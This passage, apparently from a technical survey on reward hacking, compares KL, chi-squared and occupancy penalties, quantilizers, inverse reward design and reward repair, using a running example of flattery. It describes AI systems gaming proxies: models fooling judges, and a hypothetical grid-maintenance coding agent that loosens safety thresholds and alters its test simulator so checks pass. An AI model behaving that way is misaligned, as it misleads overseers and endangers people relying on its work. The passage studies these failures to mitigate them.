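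Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a broad class of penalties on action probabilities cannot replace the occupancy penalty. The class includes any increasing function of the KL or chi-squared divergence. For every penalty in the class, there is an environment where some policy does better than the reference policy on the penalised objective but worse on the true reward.

For a chat model that answers one prompt at a time, the distinction disappears if we treat the whole answer as a single action, since the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. It returns when a model works through many turns or uses tools, because its earlier actions then affect the situations it faces later.

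### Why chi-squared instead of KL?

If training makes a behaviour k times as common as it was under the reference policy, the behaviour adds its new probability times log k to the KL divergence, and about its new probability times k to the chi-squared divergence. For example, an answer whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred adds about 0.09 to the KL divergence and 100 to the chi-squared divergence.

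A stricter way to limit the change is to cap k directly. Laidlaw and colleagues mention quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximisers. A quantilizer ranks actions by the proxy and samples from the best fraction q of the reference policy's actions, keeping their relative probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost that is never negative, the expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the reference policy's expected cost:

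expected cost ≤ (expected cost under the reference policy) / q

The bound holds even if the proxy is uncorrelated with the true reward and the cost is unknown. Best-of-n sampling satisfies the same bound with n in place of 1/q, because it never makes an answer more than n times as likely as it is under the trusted policy.

Suppose the reference policy causes a disaster one time in a billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 has a KL divergence from the reference of log 1,000, or 6.9, and a chi-squared divergence of 999. To compare the three limits, the table shows how likely the disaster could become under other policies with the same divergences.

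| Limit on the policy | Highest possible probability of the disaster |
|---|---|
| No action more than 1,000 times as likely | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chi-squared divergence of 999 | 1 in 1,000 |
| KL divergence of 6.9 | about 36 per cent |

The quantilizer's bound is useless if the reference policy already has a high expected cost, and it gets worse quickly if the agent quantilizes each step separately. With q = 0.5 at each of 20 steps, some sequences of actions can become about a million times as likely as under the reference policy. Sampling from the best half of whole sequences would limit the factor to 2, but requires an agent that can rank whole plans.

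In the running example with the even reference, a quantilizer with q = 2/3 flatters half the time and answers accurately the other half, which gives a true return of 2 in both cases. With q = 1/3 it always flatters. The designer must still choose q, and she can't determine from the bound which choice gives the higher true return.

Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence in long answers, because it compounds over a series of independent choices, whereas KL divergence adds up. If the chi-squared divergence is 0.01 per token (a word or part of a word), the total over 1,000 tokens is about 21,000, while the total KL divergence is about 5. The theoretical penalty could therefore block ordinary improvements in long answers, even harmless ones.

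### What happened in the experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in the traffic, COVID and glucose simulators that Pan and colleagues had used for their misspecified rewards. They also tested it on a chat model and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where it sees all the tomatoes as watered. For the chat model, a smaller reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

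In all five environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but training on the proxy without a penalty drove the true return well below the reference policy's. The table gives median true returns over five runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

| | Traffic | COVID | Glucose | Chat model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
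| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | | 8.54 |

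The evidence for penalising occupancy is strongest in the glucose simulator. Penalties on actions left the patient slightly worse off than the reference policy did, while penalties on occupancy closed most of the gap to training on the true reward. The case for chi-squared over KL is weaker. Using chi-squared instead of KL made a large difference in the tomato grid but a small one in the glucose simulator. In the COVID simulator, KL did better than chi-squared when the penalty covered only the states visited. For the chat model, chi-squared's advantage of 0.13 was smaller than the spread between KL runs.

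In the COVID column, the penalty prevented the disaster of unpenalised training, but it also prevented most of the possible improvement. The best policy in the table closes only about a tenth of the gap between the reference policy and one trained on the true reward.

These figures are also favourable, because each entry uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true return, which a designer without the true reward couldn't have identified. Some of the strengths Laidlaw and colleagues tried were far below what the theorem requires for any realistic correlation, so the guarantee doesn't necessarily apply to the policies in the table. They didn't train the chat model on its "true" reward, because they found that with enough optimisation a policy could hack that reward model too.

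Estimating the occupancy penalty requires an extra neural network that learns to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. Its output gives an estimate of μ/μ₀. Liu and colleagues found that the original method trained this network too little, so the policy could still visit states the reference policy never visited without incurring the full penalty. Training the network more thoroughly greatly reduced such visits in some environments. They also prove an upper bound on the estimation error, but the part of the bound that depends on sample size shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving that part takes sixteen times as much data.

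### The worst reward with a given correlation

Liu and colleagues ask for the lowest true return consistent with what the designer knows, and train the policy to make it as high as possible. Their set of possible true rewards contains every reward with correlation r to the proxy under the reference policy, and with a fixed mean and standard deviation. In the same units as before, the lowest gain over this set is

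r P − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − P²)

We can derive this by reversing the subtraction in the earlier proof. Subtracting r times the proxy from the true reward leaves an unknown remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The policy's move away from the reference has squared length χ², of which P² lies along the proxy. Only the rest of the move, with squared length χ² − P², can change the expected value of the remainder. In the worst case, the remainder points in exactly the opposite direction to that part of the move.

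The formula has the same form as the worst-case return of Karwowski and colleagues, with r in place of cos θ. Their distance measure treats all states and actions alike, while this one stretches distances in the directions that the reference policy rarely explores. A lower bound on the correlation is enough to use the formula, because a correlation above the assumed one only improves the worst case for a policy with a higher proxy return than the reference.

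With the even reference in case two, the formula gives the true returns, −1.0 for always flattering and +1.8 for the policy that flatters with probability 8/15 and otherwise answers accurately. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound gives −1.10 and +1.04. The second policy has moved exactly in the proxy's direction, so χ² equals P² and the formula's penalty is zero, whereas their bound penalises any move away from the reference. The formula matches the true returns exactly because the example is so small. With three answers, only two rewards have the right correlation, mean and standard deviation, and the true reward in case two is one of them.

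In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on the new objective had better worst-case returns than those trained with the earlier method and remained competitive on the true reward. The improvement in worst-case return is weak evidence on its own, because the new method maximises that quantity. The researchers also left out trajectories that visited places the reference policy never went, where the worst-case reward has no lower limit, and reported separately how often this happened.

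A more informative test evaluated the policies on 1,000 possible rewards at each of several levels of correlation, including levels other than the one used in training. In the traffic and COVID simulators, the new policies had a higher average return and less variation across a wide range of levels. These rewards were random combinations of known features, so the test provides little evidence about harm that depends on other features.

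A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of such features (for example, commuting time, acceleration and the distance between cars), with unknown, non-negative weights. The designer can then use the worst-case weights to see which features the policy is neglecting. This version did best when the assumption held, but lost its advantage when the true reward included features absent from training.

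Liu and colleagues have no principled way to choose r. They tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. But a smaller r describes a wider range of disagreement, so worst-case returns at different values of r aren't directly comparable. A designer who can score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour would do better to estimate r directly.

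### KL penalties in language-model training

In RLHF the reference is the original model, and the KL penalty is meant to keep training close to the answers on which the reward model was accurate. The penalty takes little compute, because both models assign a probability to every token and the divergence for the whole answer is the sum of its per-token terms.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward has a heavy tail. They prove that, for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, a policy can have an average score as high as you like while its KL divergence from the original policy is as small as you like.

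The policy that achieves this behaves normally almost all the time. Suppose the chance that one of the original model's answers scores above x is x⁻³, for x above 1. Raising the probability of answers scoring above 1,000 to one in 100 increases the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising the probability of answers scoring above a million to only one in 100,000 also increases the average by about 15, but with a KL divergence of 0.0003. The further out in the tail the added probability goes, the smaller the KL divergence needed for the same gain.

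If the chance of scoring above x were e^(−x) instead, the same two shifts would each raise the average by about 10 and require about 10 nats of KL divergence, so going further out would not increase the gain per nat.

If the extreme scores are errors, the heavy-tailed policy does no better on the true reward. In the second shift, 99,999 answers in 100,000 come from essentially the original distribution, so the true value barely changes unless the remaining answer is extraordinarily good or bad. "Catastrophic" in the title therefore means that all the benefits of optimisation are lost. The model ends up about as useful as it was before training, while its proxy reward rises enormously.

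A chi-squared penalty would heavily penalise this trick in the example, where the two shifts have chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and 100 million. The inequality used in Laidlaw and colleagues' proof also implies that no policy can raise its average score by more than √χ² standard deviations, so a chi-squared penalty fails in this way only if the scores have infinite variance.

Kwa and colleagues point out that training with a KL penalty may never find the policies that fail this way, since they are only one family among many that score well. Bounding the reward also rules these policies out, but clipping scores to a fixed range can introduce an error of its own. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards gets the same reward for every loss beyond the limit, so it has no reason to prefer the smaller of two such losses.

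They also tested two open reward models, scoring 30,000 random strings of tokens with each and 16,000 outputs of a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from one ambiguous result on random strings. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. If the chat model were changed to give the best string they found one time in a hundred, its KL divergence from the original would be about 13 nats and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, whereas a heavy tail would allow a large gain in reward at a small KL divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it doesn't rule out rarer, higher scores.

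Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit, provided the true value has no upper limit. But Gao and colleagues had seen the gold reward fall under strong optimisation. If reward models have light tails, the most likely explanation is that their errors depend on the true value.

Dependence between the error and the true value can do damage even when the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, scores are noisy for ordinary answers and exact for unusually good or bad ones. The highest scores then belong almost entirely to ordinary answers with large positive errors, so under strong selection the true value falls back to its average.

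They conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has. Limited training and a good starting model plausibly contributed too.

### Penalising sharp peaks instead of distance

KL penalties also slow training. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that recent work, including on the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models, has dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards. They propose replacing it with one that doesn't tie the model to its starting point.

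Ackermann and colleagues start from the idea that reward hacking often exploits narrow peaks in the proxy. A model that grades mathematics might give full marks to a wrong answer in one layout and much lower marks to nearly the same answer in another. If the true reward changes smoothly between similar answers, a sharp jump in the proxy must be an error. They therefore penalise the squared length of the gradient, which measures how quickly the average reward changes as the policy's parameters change. They estimate the effect of this penalty by computing the gradient, moving the parameters slightly along it and computing the gradient again.

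One experiment trained a half-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, with a larger model as the judge. Without gradient regularisation, the gradient grew suddenly when the model began to fool the judge, and the true reward collapsed. Gradient regularisation prevented this collapse. It also did better than a KL penalty across the paper's experiments with learned rewards, rule-based rewards and model judges.

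The theory behind it is less general than these results. It assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, while language models choose among discrete tokens. It also requires a measure of distance between answers under which the true reward is smooth. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover a proxy that is wrong over a broad, flat region. Flattery in the running example could be such a region, if raters like it in any wording and on any subject. If an assistant already flatters all the time, small changes to its parameters hardly change its average rating, so there is almost no gradient to penalise.

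### Applying the penalty only where the proxy looks unreliable

Another way to reduce the KL penalty's drawbacks is to apply it to fewer outputs. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that generate images from text. In the paper's example, a model trained the ordinary way maximises a reward for legible writing in an image by generating noisy, unrealistic pictures.

Their method compares each image's rank in a batch under the proxy with its average rank under two other reward models. If the proxy ranks an image far higher than the other two do, the method treats the proxy's score for that image as unreliable. He and colleagues find that penalising only about the most suspicious 10 per cent of images is enough to prevent reward hacking, and the policy can still optimise the proxy freely on the rest. The method works only when the reward models make different mistakes. If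 all three had learned from raters who like flattery, their rankings would agree and the method would not flag it.

He and colleagues also replace the reference model from time to time with a recent version of the model in training, so that the reference no longer holds back good outputs that the original model rarely produced. With a fixed reference and a KL penalty, if two images have the same proxy reward but one was a thousand times rarer under the reference, it stays a thousand times rarer in the best penalised policy.

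But updating the reference gives up the original guarantee. If each round can at most double the probability of an answer, ten rounds can multiply it by up to 1,024. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward can also change with the reference. A designer who wants a bound like Laidlaw and colleagues' after each update would have to score a fresh sample of the new reference's behaviour. She would also miss a series of small losses if she compared each version only with the one before it.

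### How much depends on the reference policy

Every fixed-reference guarantee in this section is relative to the reference policy, and a poor reference can make it useless. The next table uses the ratings and true values from case two, and the designer knows the correlation exactly. For each reference, the right-hand columns describe the policy with the highest worst-case return under Liu and colleagues' formula.

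| Reference: flattery, accuracy, silence | Correlation | True return of the reference | How often the new policy flatters | True return of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.68 | 0 | 53% | 1.80 |
| 0.01, 0.495, 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 2% | 4.86 |
| 0.495, 0.01, 0.495 | 0.93 | −2.43 | 98% | −0.90 |

The new policy beats its reference every time, as the method guarantees. But in the last row, the new policy nearly always gives damaging flattery and does worse than answering at random. The reference rarely answered accurately, so the method treats accurate answers as unfamiliar and flattery as safe.

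The second reference leads to a much better result because it seldom flatters, although its own true return is only slightly higher than the first one's. A reference policy is most useful when it avoids the behaviour that the proxy overrates, whatever its other faults. A model trained on human writing may be a good reference for avoiding strange or nonsensical answers, which people rarely write, but it is a worse one for avoiding flattery, since people often flatter in writing.

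The same restriction applies to good behaviour. Suppose a correct solution to a hard problem has a probability of one in a million under the reference. √χ² would be about 1,000 for a policy that always gave this solution. With a correlation of 0.9, the solution would have to score 436 standard deviations above the reference's average before the bound guaranteed any improvement. The KL divergence for the same change is only 13.8 nats, which is one reason a KL penalty leaves more room for learning. But KL divergence doesn't distinguish a rare correct solution from a rare exploit. If the reference never gives the solution at all, both penalties rule it out.

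A penalty for moving away from the reference therefore makes most sense when the reference is already good and the designer wants a modest improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the reference is nearly optimal by the true reward, any policy whose lower bound is not negative is nearly optimal too. The penalty makes much less sense for teaching a model to do something the reference can hardly do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* deals with cases where no good reference exists, and uses a poor one only as a source of comparisons for correcting the proxy.

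## Treating the reward as evidence and correcting it

A designer can treat the proxy as evidence about the true reward, then collect more evidence to correct the proxy's errors. Stopping early and staying close to a trusted policy both leave those errors in place.

### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe in *Inverse Reward Design* that a designer writes a reward with certain environments in mind and checks that it produces good behaviour there. The reward is therefore good evidence of what she wants in those environments, but weak evidence about anything they don't contain.

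In their example, Alice programs a robot to cross dirt and grass, and the robot later meets lava. Her reward has no penalty for lava. But adding a huge one would not have changed the robot's behaviour on any map she considered, so the missing penalty is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. People interpret speech in a similar way. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would normally have said so.

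To turn this into a calculation, let φ list the features of a trajectory, such as the number of steps on grass, and let w list their true weights, so that the true return is w·φ. Let φ̃ be the average features of the agent's behaviour when it optimises the proxy in the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to better behaviour there:

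P(proxy | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The number β measures her skill. At β = 0 she writes a reward at random, and as β grows she almost always writes one of the best available. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each possible true reward after seeing the proxy:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before seeing the proxy. The normalising constant Z(w) sums exp(β w·φ) over every proxy the designer could have written, where φ is the average features each proxy leads to. Without Z(w), adding ten points to every trajectory would make a reward function look e^(10β) times as probable, although its ranking of behaviour would not change.

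Z(w) is hard to compute because each term requires solving a planning problem to find out how the agent would behave under that proxy. Many sampling algorithms avoid computing normalising constants by comparing two candidates, so that the constant cancels, but Z doesn't cancel because it depends on w.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample. The other sums over trajectories instead of proxies. This amounts to inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from demonstrations), with the proxy's behaviour in training treated as β expert demonstrations.

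### What the inference can and can't discover

In the running example, much depends on where the designer tested the proxy. Suppose the true reward is equally likely to be the ratings themselves, case one or case two. Let β be 1, and let the assistant always give the available answer with the highest proxy reward. Suppose also that equal numbers of the rewards the designer might have written favour each available answer.

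| Possible true reward (flattery, accuracy, silence) | Posterior if flattery was impossible in training | Posterior if flattery was possible in training |
|---|---|---|
| The ratings: 3, 2, −5 | 33% | 86% |
| Case one: 1, 3, −4 | 33% | 14% |
| Case two: −1, 5, −4 | 33% | 0.3% |

If the training questions did not allow flattery, the proxy led the assistant to answer accurately, which all three rewards favour over silence. The posterior therefore equals the prior, and the rating of 3 for flattery has no effect on it. If the questions did allow flattery, the assistant flattered in training and the designer kept the reward anyway, which the inference treats as strong evidence that she wanted flattery.

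Inverse reward design protects against situations the designer never considered, but not against her mistakes about situations she did consider. If her raters like flattery, the method makes the agent more confident in their error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer's errors is simple and leave systematic biases to future work.

Evidence from several environments can narrow the posterior. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each environment, so she doesn't need to find one that works in all of them. The method combines the proxies as independent evidence about one true reward. The independence assumption fails if she forgets the same thing in every environment.

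### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. They recorded how often the robot entered lava, in four versions of the task:

- The robot has a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, but training gives no information about lava's weight.
- Two sensors agree about every terrain in training, but in the test lava looks like grass to one and like the target to the other.
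- The robot sees only 50 noisy measurements of each cell, and the designer fits a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
- A classifier first labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depends on its output.

A robot that took the proxy literally often drove into the lava. With inverse reward design and cautious planning, the robot largely avoided it in the first three versions. The classifier version was much harder for every method, partly because the classifier could label a lava cell as the target before any reward was applied.

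The third version is the most encouraging, because nobody had given the robot a concept of lava. But the maps were small enough for the planning problem to be solved exactly and repeatedly during inference. The researchers also chose their planning method by comparing several on the first two versions, so the results on those two are somewhat biased in its favour.

### Planning with the posterior

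Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of rewards from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the best worst case across that sample. Maximising the expected return under the posterior would ignore how uncertain the true reward is. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim of the worst-case approach as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sample.

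The worst case can be taken over the whole trajectory or at each step separately. Suppose a route crosses lava and a swamp, and the sample contains one reward that penalises only lava and another that penalises only swamps. The worst single reward for the whole trajectory penalises only one of the two crossings, while using the worst reward at each step penalises both. The step-by-step version is more cautious and worked much better in the experiments. The researchers suspect this is because a small sample may contain no single reward that gives a low value to every terrain.

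The choice of zero matters here too. Suppose the posterior makes all three rewards equally likely, and the assistant must settle on one answer. If a random answer counts as zero, accuracy is worth at least 2 under every reward and flattery can be worth −1, so the assistant answers accurately. If flattery counts as zero, accuracy is worth −1 under the ratings, so the assistant flatters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting zero at the average features from training, probably because their test maps resembled the training maps. A different choice could be better elsewhere.

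A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that would have been good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and expect that telling the gold from the lava will require follow-up questions to the designer.

### Learning from the person while acting

In an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan introduced the idea in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The robot starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it as it watches the person act. This gives the person a reason to teach, and the robot a reason to ask or wait when the answer could change its action.

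Suppose an assistant gives 90 per cent probability to the ratings being the true reward and 10 per cent to case two. Without asking, its best choice is to flatter, which has an expected value of 2.6, against 2.3 for accuracy. If it could first ask the user and get a reliable reply, it would flatter or answer accurately depending on the reply, for an expected value of 3.2. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the act of asking lowers the expected value by less than 0.6. The same reasoning can give a robot a reason to let a person switch it off, since the person's decision is evidence about the reward.

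These benefits depend on the assistant's model of the user. Suppose that in case two she still asks for flattery 80 per cent of the time, because she enjoys it. An assistant that knew this would gain only 0.12 from asking the question. An assistant that believed her replies were always reliable would become certain after one request for flattery. Its average true return in case two would be 0.2, compared with 5 for always answering accurately. Later complaints would not change its belief, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero.

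A prior that leaves out the true reward causes the same problem from the start. If the assistant had given case two no probability, it would have had no reason to ask. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only a prior over rewards and a feasible way of approximating the posterior, but someone must still choose the prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if their robot represented terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would describe what Alice wants. The robot could then become confident in a reward that is only the least bad of those it can represent.

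### Repairing a hand-written reward

Priors over rewards are hard to write down, particularly for experts in medicine or traffic who don't work on machine learning. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* instead starts from a single proxy reward that these experts write. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), treats the true reward as the proxy plus an unknown correction g(s, a, s′) that depends on the state, action and next state. If the proxy is badly wrong about only a few transitions, g should be easier to learn than a whole reward function.

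PBRR repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the proxy plus the current correction.
2. Sample trajectories from that policy and from a reference policy.
3. Ask which is better in every pair that has one trajectory from each.
4. Fit g again to all the comparisons so far.

This method uses the queries on behaviour that the current reward rates highly. If the reward overrates something, the trained policy will probably do it often, and its behaviour can be compared with the reference policy's.

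To fit g, PBRR assumes that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

where R is the return of the whole trajectory. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is also standard in RLHF. Comparisons alone don't settle whether to raise the reward of the better trajectory or lower that of the worse one, so PBRR adds two penalties. If the original proxy ranked a pair correctly, PBRR penalises corrections to either trajectory. If the proxy ranked it wrongly, PBRR penalises corrections to the preferred trajectory only, so the fit mostly lowers the reward of the worse one. The penalties weaken as more comparisons agree with the proxy, which lets the data override them.

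In case two of the running example, suppose the reference policy always answers accurately. A well-informed judge prefers its answer to the flattering one, so PBRR lowers the reward for flattery from 3 to below 2, and the next policy answers accurately. If the reference policy is always silent instead, the judge prefers flattery, since a true value of −1 is better than −4. Flattery is already rated above silence, so PBRR changes nothing and the assistant keeps flattering. The paper gives an abstract example of PBRR succeeding and one of it failing. In the first, which has n actions, PBRR needs one comparison, while comparing random pairs takes n/2 on average.

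### The guarantees and their conditions

The paper proves that the total regret of the policies it compares grows no faster than √T over T rounds, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round shrinks roughly like 1/√T. The theorem assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of known features of the trajectory, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the sizes of the features and weights have known limits. A second version covers an environment whose responses the designer doesn't know, but its bound also grows with the number of states, the number of actions and the trajectory length.

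The guarantee also depends on a fallback rule for choosing which policies to compare. PBRR keeps a set of policies that could still be optimal given the comparisons so far. If the trained policy or the reference policy is no longer in that set, or if comparing the two would be much less informative than the best available comparison, PBRR compares the most informative pair instead. The resulting bound is a constant factor worse than that of an earlier method that always compares the most informative pair, so the theorem isn't evidence that PBRR learns faster.

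The bound can also be very loose. One of its constants grows exponentially with the largest return the assumed limits allow, and is about 22,000 when that return is 10. In the experiments, the researchers switched the fallback off because they couldn't compute the set of possibly optimal policies for complex rewards. The regret bound therefore doesn't cover their results.

Without the fallback, a different theorem shows that if the trained policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. Each of its trajectories is optimal under the repaired reward, so it ranks at least as high as any reference trajectory. If the repaired reward agrees with every comparison, the true reward must rank these trajectories the same way. But the proof assumes noiseless judgements of regret on every pair of trajectories the two policies can produce, whereas the experiments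 used noisy judgements of return on a sample.

### How many comparisons it took

The researchers tested PBRR in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators and in a harder version of the tomato-watering grid. They deliberately used weak reference policies. The tomato policy, for instance, had learned to water only a few of the plants.

| Environment | Steps in each trajectory or segment | Comparisons per round | Trajectories or segments behind them |
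|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 100 | 361 | 38 |
| Traffic | 300 | 361 | 38 |
| Glucose | 1,920 | 1,521 | 78 |
| Pandemic | 192 | 6,241 | 158 |

After two rounds (722 comparisons in the tomato environment and 12,482 in the pandemic one), PBRR did substantially better than every alternative in every environment except traffic, where it matched RLHF from scratch. It eventually beat the reference policy in all four environments, and no alternative overtook it after the first round. These results are averages over three runs, and in traffic PBRR's lead over the alternatives wasn't always statistically significant.

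The alternatives failed in different ways on the tomato grid. In RLHF from scratch, people preferred trajectories that visited more tomatoes, so the reward model learned to reward every visit, and the agent stayed beside a single plant. Another method corrected the proxy but compared the trained policy's trajectories only with one another. Those trajectories all led to the sprinkler, which the proxy overrates, so the comparisons only showed which tomatoes were worth passing on the way. PBRR without its two penalties raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, and the agent never explored the plants that the reference policy neglected.

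All the preferences came from a simulator that used the true reward plus noise, because so many expert judgements would have been too expensive. A person might also struggle to compare two traffic simulations of 300 steps each. But the 361 comparisons involve only 38 trajectories, so an expert who could reliably score each trajectory would have far less work.

The repaired reward was still a proxy. Training on it for longer than usual did no harm in the traffic and pandemic simulators, but in the glucose simulator the true return eventually fell. The researchers suggest training new policies for only as long as PBRR did during the repair, which combines correction with early stopping.

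### Asking only when the answer matters

Many methods choose queries where the learned reward is most uncertain, which can waste queries. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* notes that most possible insulin treatments are bad for the patient, and that we learn little about what a good treatment looks like by finding out exactly how bad each of these is. It also reports that choosing queries by rough estimates of uncertainty has brought only modest gains for language models.

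The iterative algorithm of Karwowski and colleagues queries for a better proxy only when their stopping rule would halt training, so it makes no queries about disagreements that don't affect the next step. In case two of the running example, it makes no queries until the assistant has stopped being silent and the path reaches its corner.

Suppose the designer then pays for an expert review, which gives a new proxy of 0 for flattery, 4 for accuracy and −4 for silence, guaranteed to lie within 11 degrees of the true reward. Moving towards accuracy now gains 2.83 per unit of distance, well above the threshold of 1.08. Training can safely continue until the model always answers accurately, which in case two is worth 5 instead of the 1.80 at the corner. The designer needed only one query, which didn't have to determine the exact value of silence.

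The number of queries is finite because the polytope has finitely many faces. Once the angle is small enough, the proxy and the true reward point in broadly the same direction on every face where the proxy still has a direction to follow. But "small enough" may mean a tiny angle in a large environment, and each review has to come with a reliable bound. (The printed algorithm starts from a random reward and assumes an angle of at most 90 degrees, which is false half the time. A designer would do better to start from her own proxy.)

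### Updating the reward during use

Marklund and colleagues argue for continuing to update the reward after the agent starts work. The designer can react to what she sees the agent do, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and may find evidence of her wishes in the environment. She can usually fix a particular failure once she knows about it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

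Updating the proxy could reduce how much information the designer has to supply. By Marklund and colleagues' bound, the designer in the earlier example needs about 2.3 million bits if she writes the proxy beforehand, because she has to cover a million groups of outcomes when only one will be attainable. If she could wait until she knew which one, she would need about 2.3 bits. But she would have to recognise a safe outcome before the agent acted. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether continual updating would prevent catastrophe.

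The evidence from language models is limited. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retraining the reward model between rounds reduced overoptimisation but didn't remove it. The PBRR experiments didn't include a language model.

### What more feedback can't correct

Feedback is also a proxy. If the judges in the running example are users who value answers exactly as they rate them, the Bradley–Terry model predicts they will prefer flattery to accuracy 73 per cent of the time. Collecting more comparisons would make that estimate more precise, and PBRR would leave the ratings unchanged. Judges who knew the true values in case two would choose accuracy 99.8 per cent of the time.

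The assumed link between preferences and rewards can also be wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cites evidence that, when people compare short segments of behaviour, regret explains their choices better than total reward does. Someone might prefer a segment with good decisions in a bad situation to one with poor decisions in a good situation. A method that fits total reward to such choices will assign the wrong rewards to the situations.

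Correction can also come too late, because PBRR has to train a policy on the proxy and observe the result to find out which behaviour the proxy rewards too highly. In the glucose task, the first policy sacrifices the patient's health to save money, which is acceptable only because the patient is simulated. A regret bound of order √T doesn't rule out early disasters either, since it limits the total loss and not the largest single loss.

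Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer sees fewer outages and no failed tests, and has no reason to correct the reward until the grid fails.

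## What the proxy view requires before a system is deployed

The agent that maintains the electricity grid keeps optimising its proxy reward after deployment, but many systems don't, because developers freeze the model's weights before release. A deployer therefore has to know whether anything still optimises the proxy once people are using the system.

### Training, use and frozen policies

During training, an algorithm changes the model's weights to raise the proxy return. Goodharting, the stopping rule and the penalties for moving away from a reference policy all concern this stage. A system that keeps learning from its users' ratings after release is still in training, so these results apply to it, but its mistakes now affect real people.

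A system with fixed weights can also optimise the proxy at the time of use, by searching possible plans for the one with the highest predicted reward or by using best-of-n sampling. This can achieve as much as training. OpenAI's WebGPT answered questions by browsing the web, and OpenAI reported that the best of 64 answers beat a model trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites. Best-of-n is also easier to control, since a deployer can lower n as soon as something goes wrong.

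Letting an agent retry until its work passes a test has a similar effect. Suppose 99 per cent of a coding agent's attempts at a hard problem are honest and pass 2 per cent of the time, while the other 1 per cent are special-purpose code that always passes. With one attempt, the user has a 1 per cent chance of getting the special-purpose code. If the agent can make up to ten attempts and stops at the first pass, the chance rises to almost 9 per cent with no change to the weights.

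A frozen policy has fixed weights, and nothing selects among its outputs by a score. In a given environment its true return is a fixed number, which a deployer can estimate by having experts score a sample of its behaviour. She can do this without a theorem about maximising proxies, however bad the training reward was. But the true return is Σ η(s, a) R(s, a), where R is the true reward and the occupancy measure η depends on the environment as well as the policy. New users, new tools or longer tasks change η, so an estimate from before the change may no longer hold.

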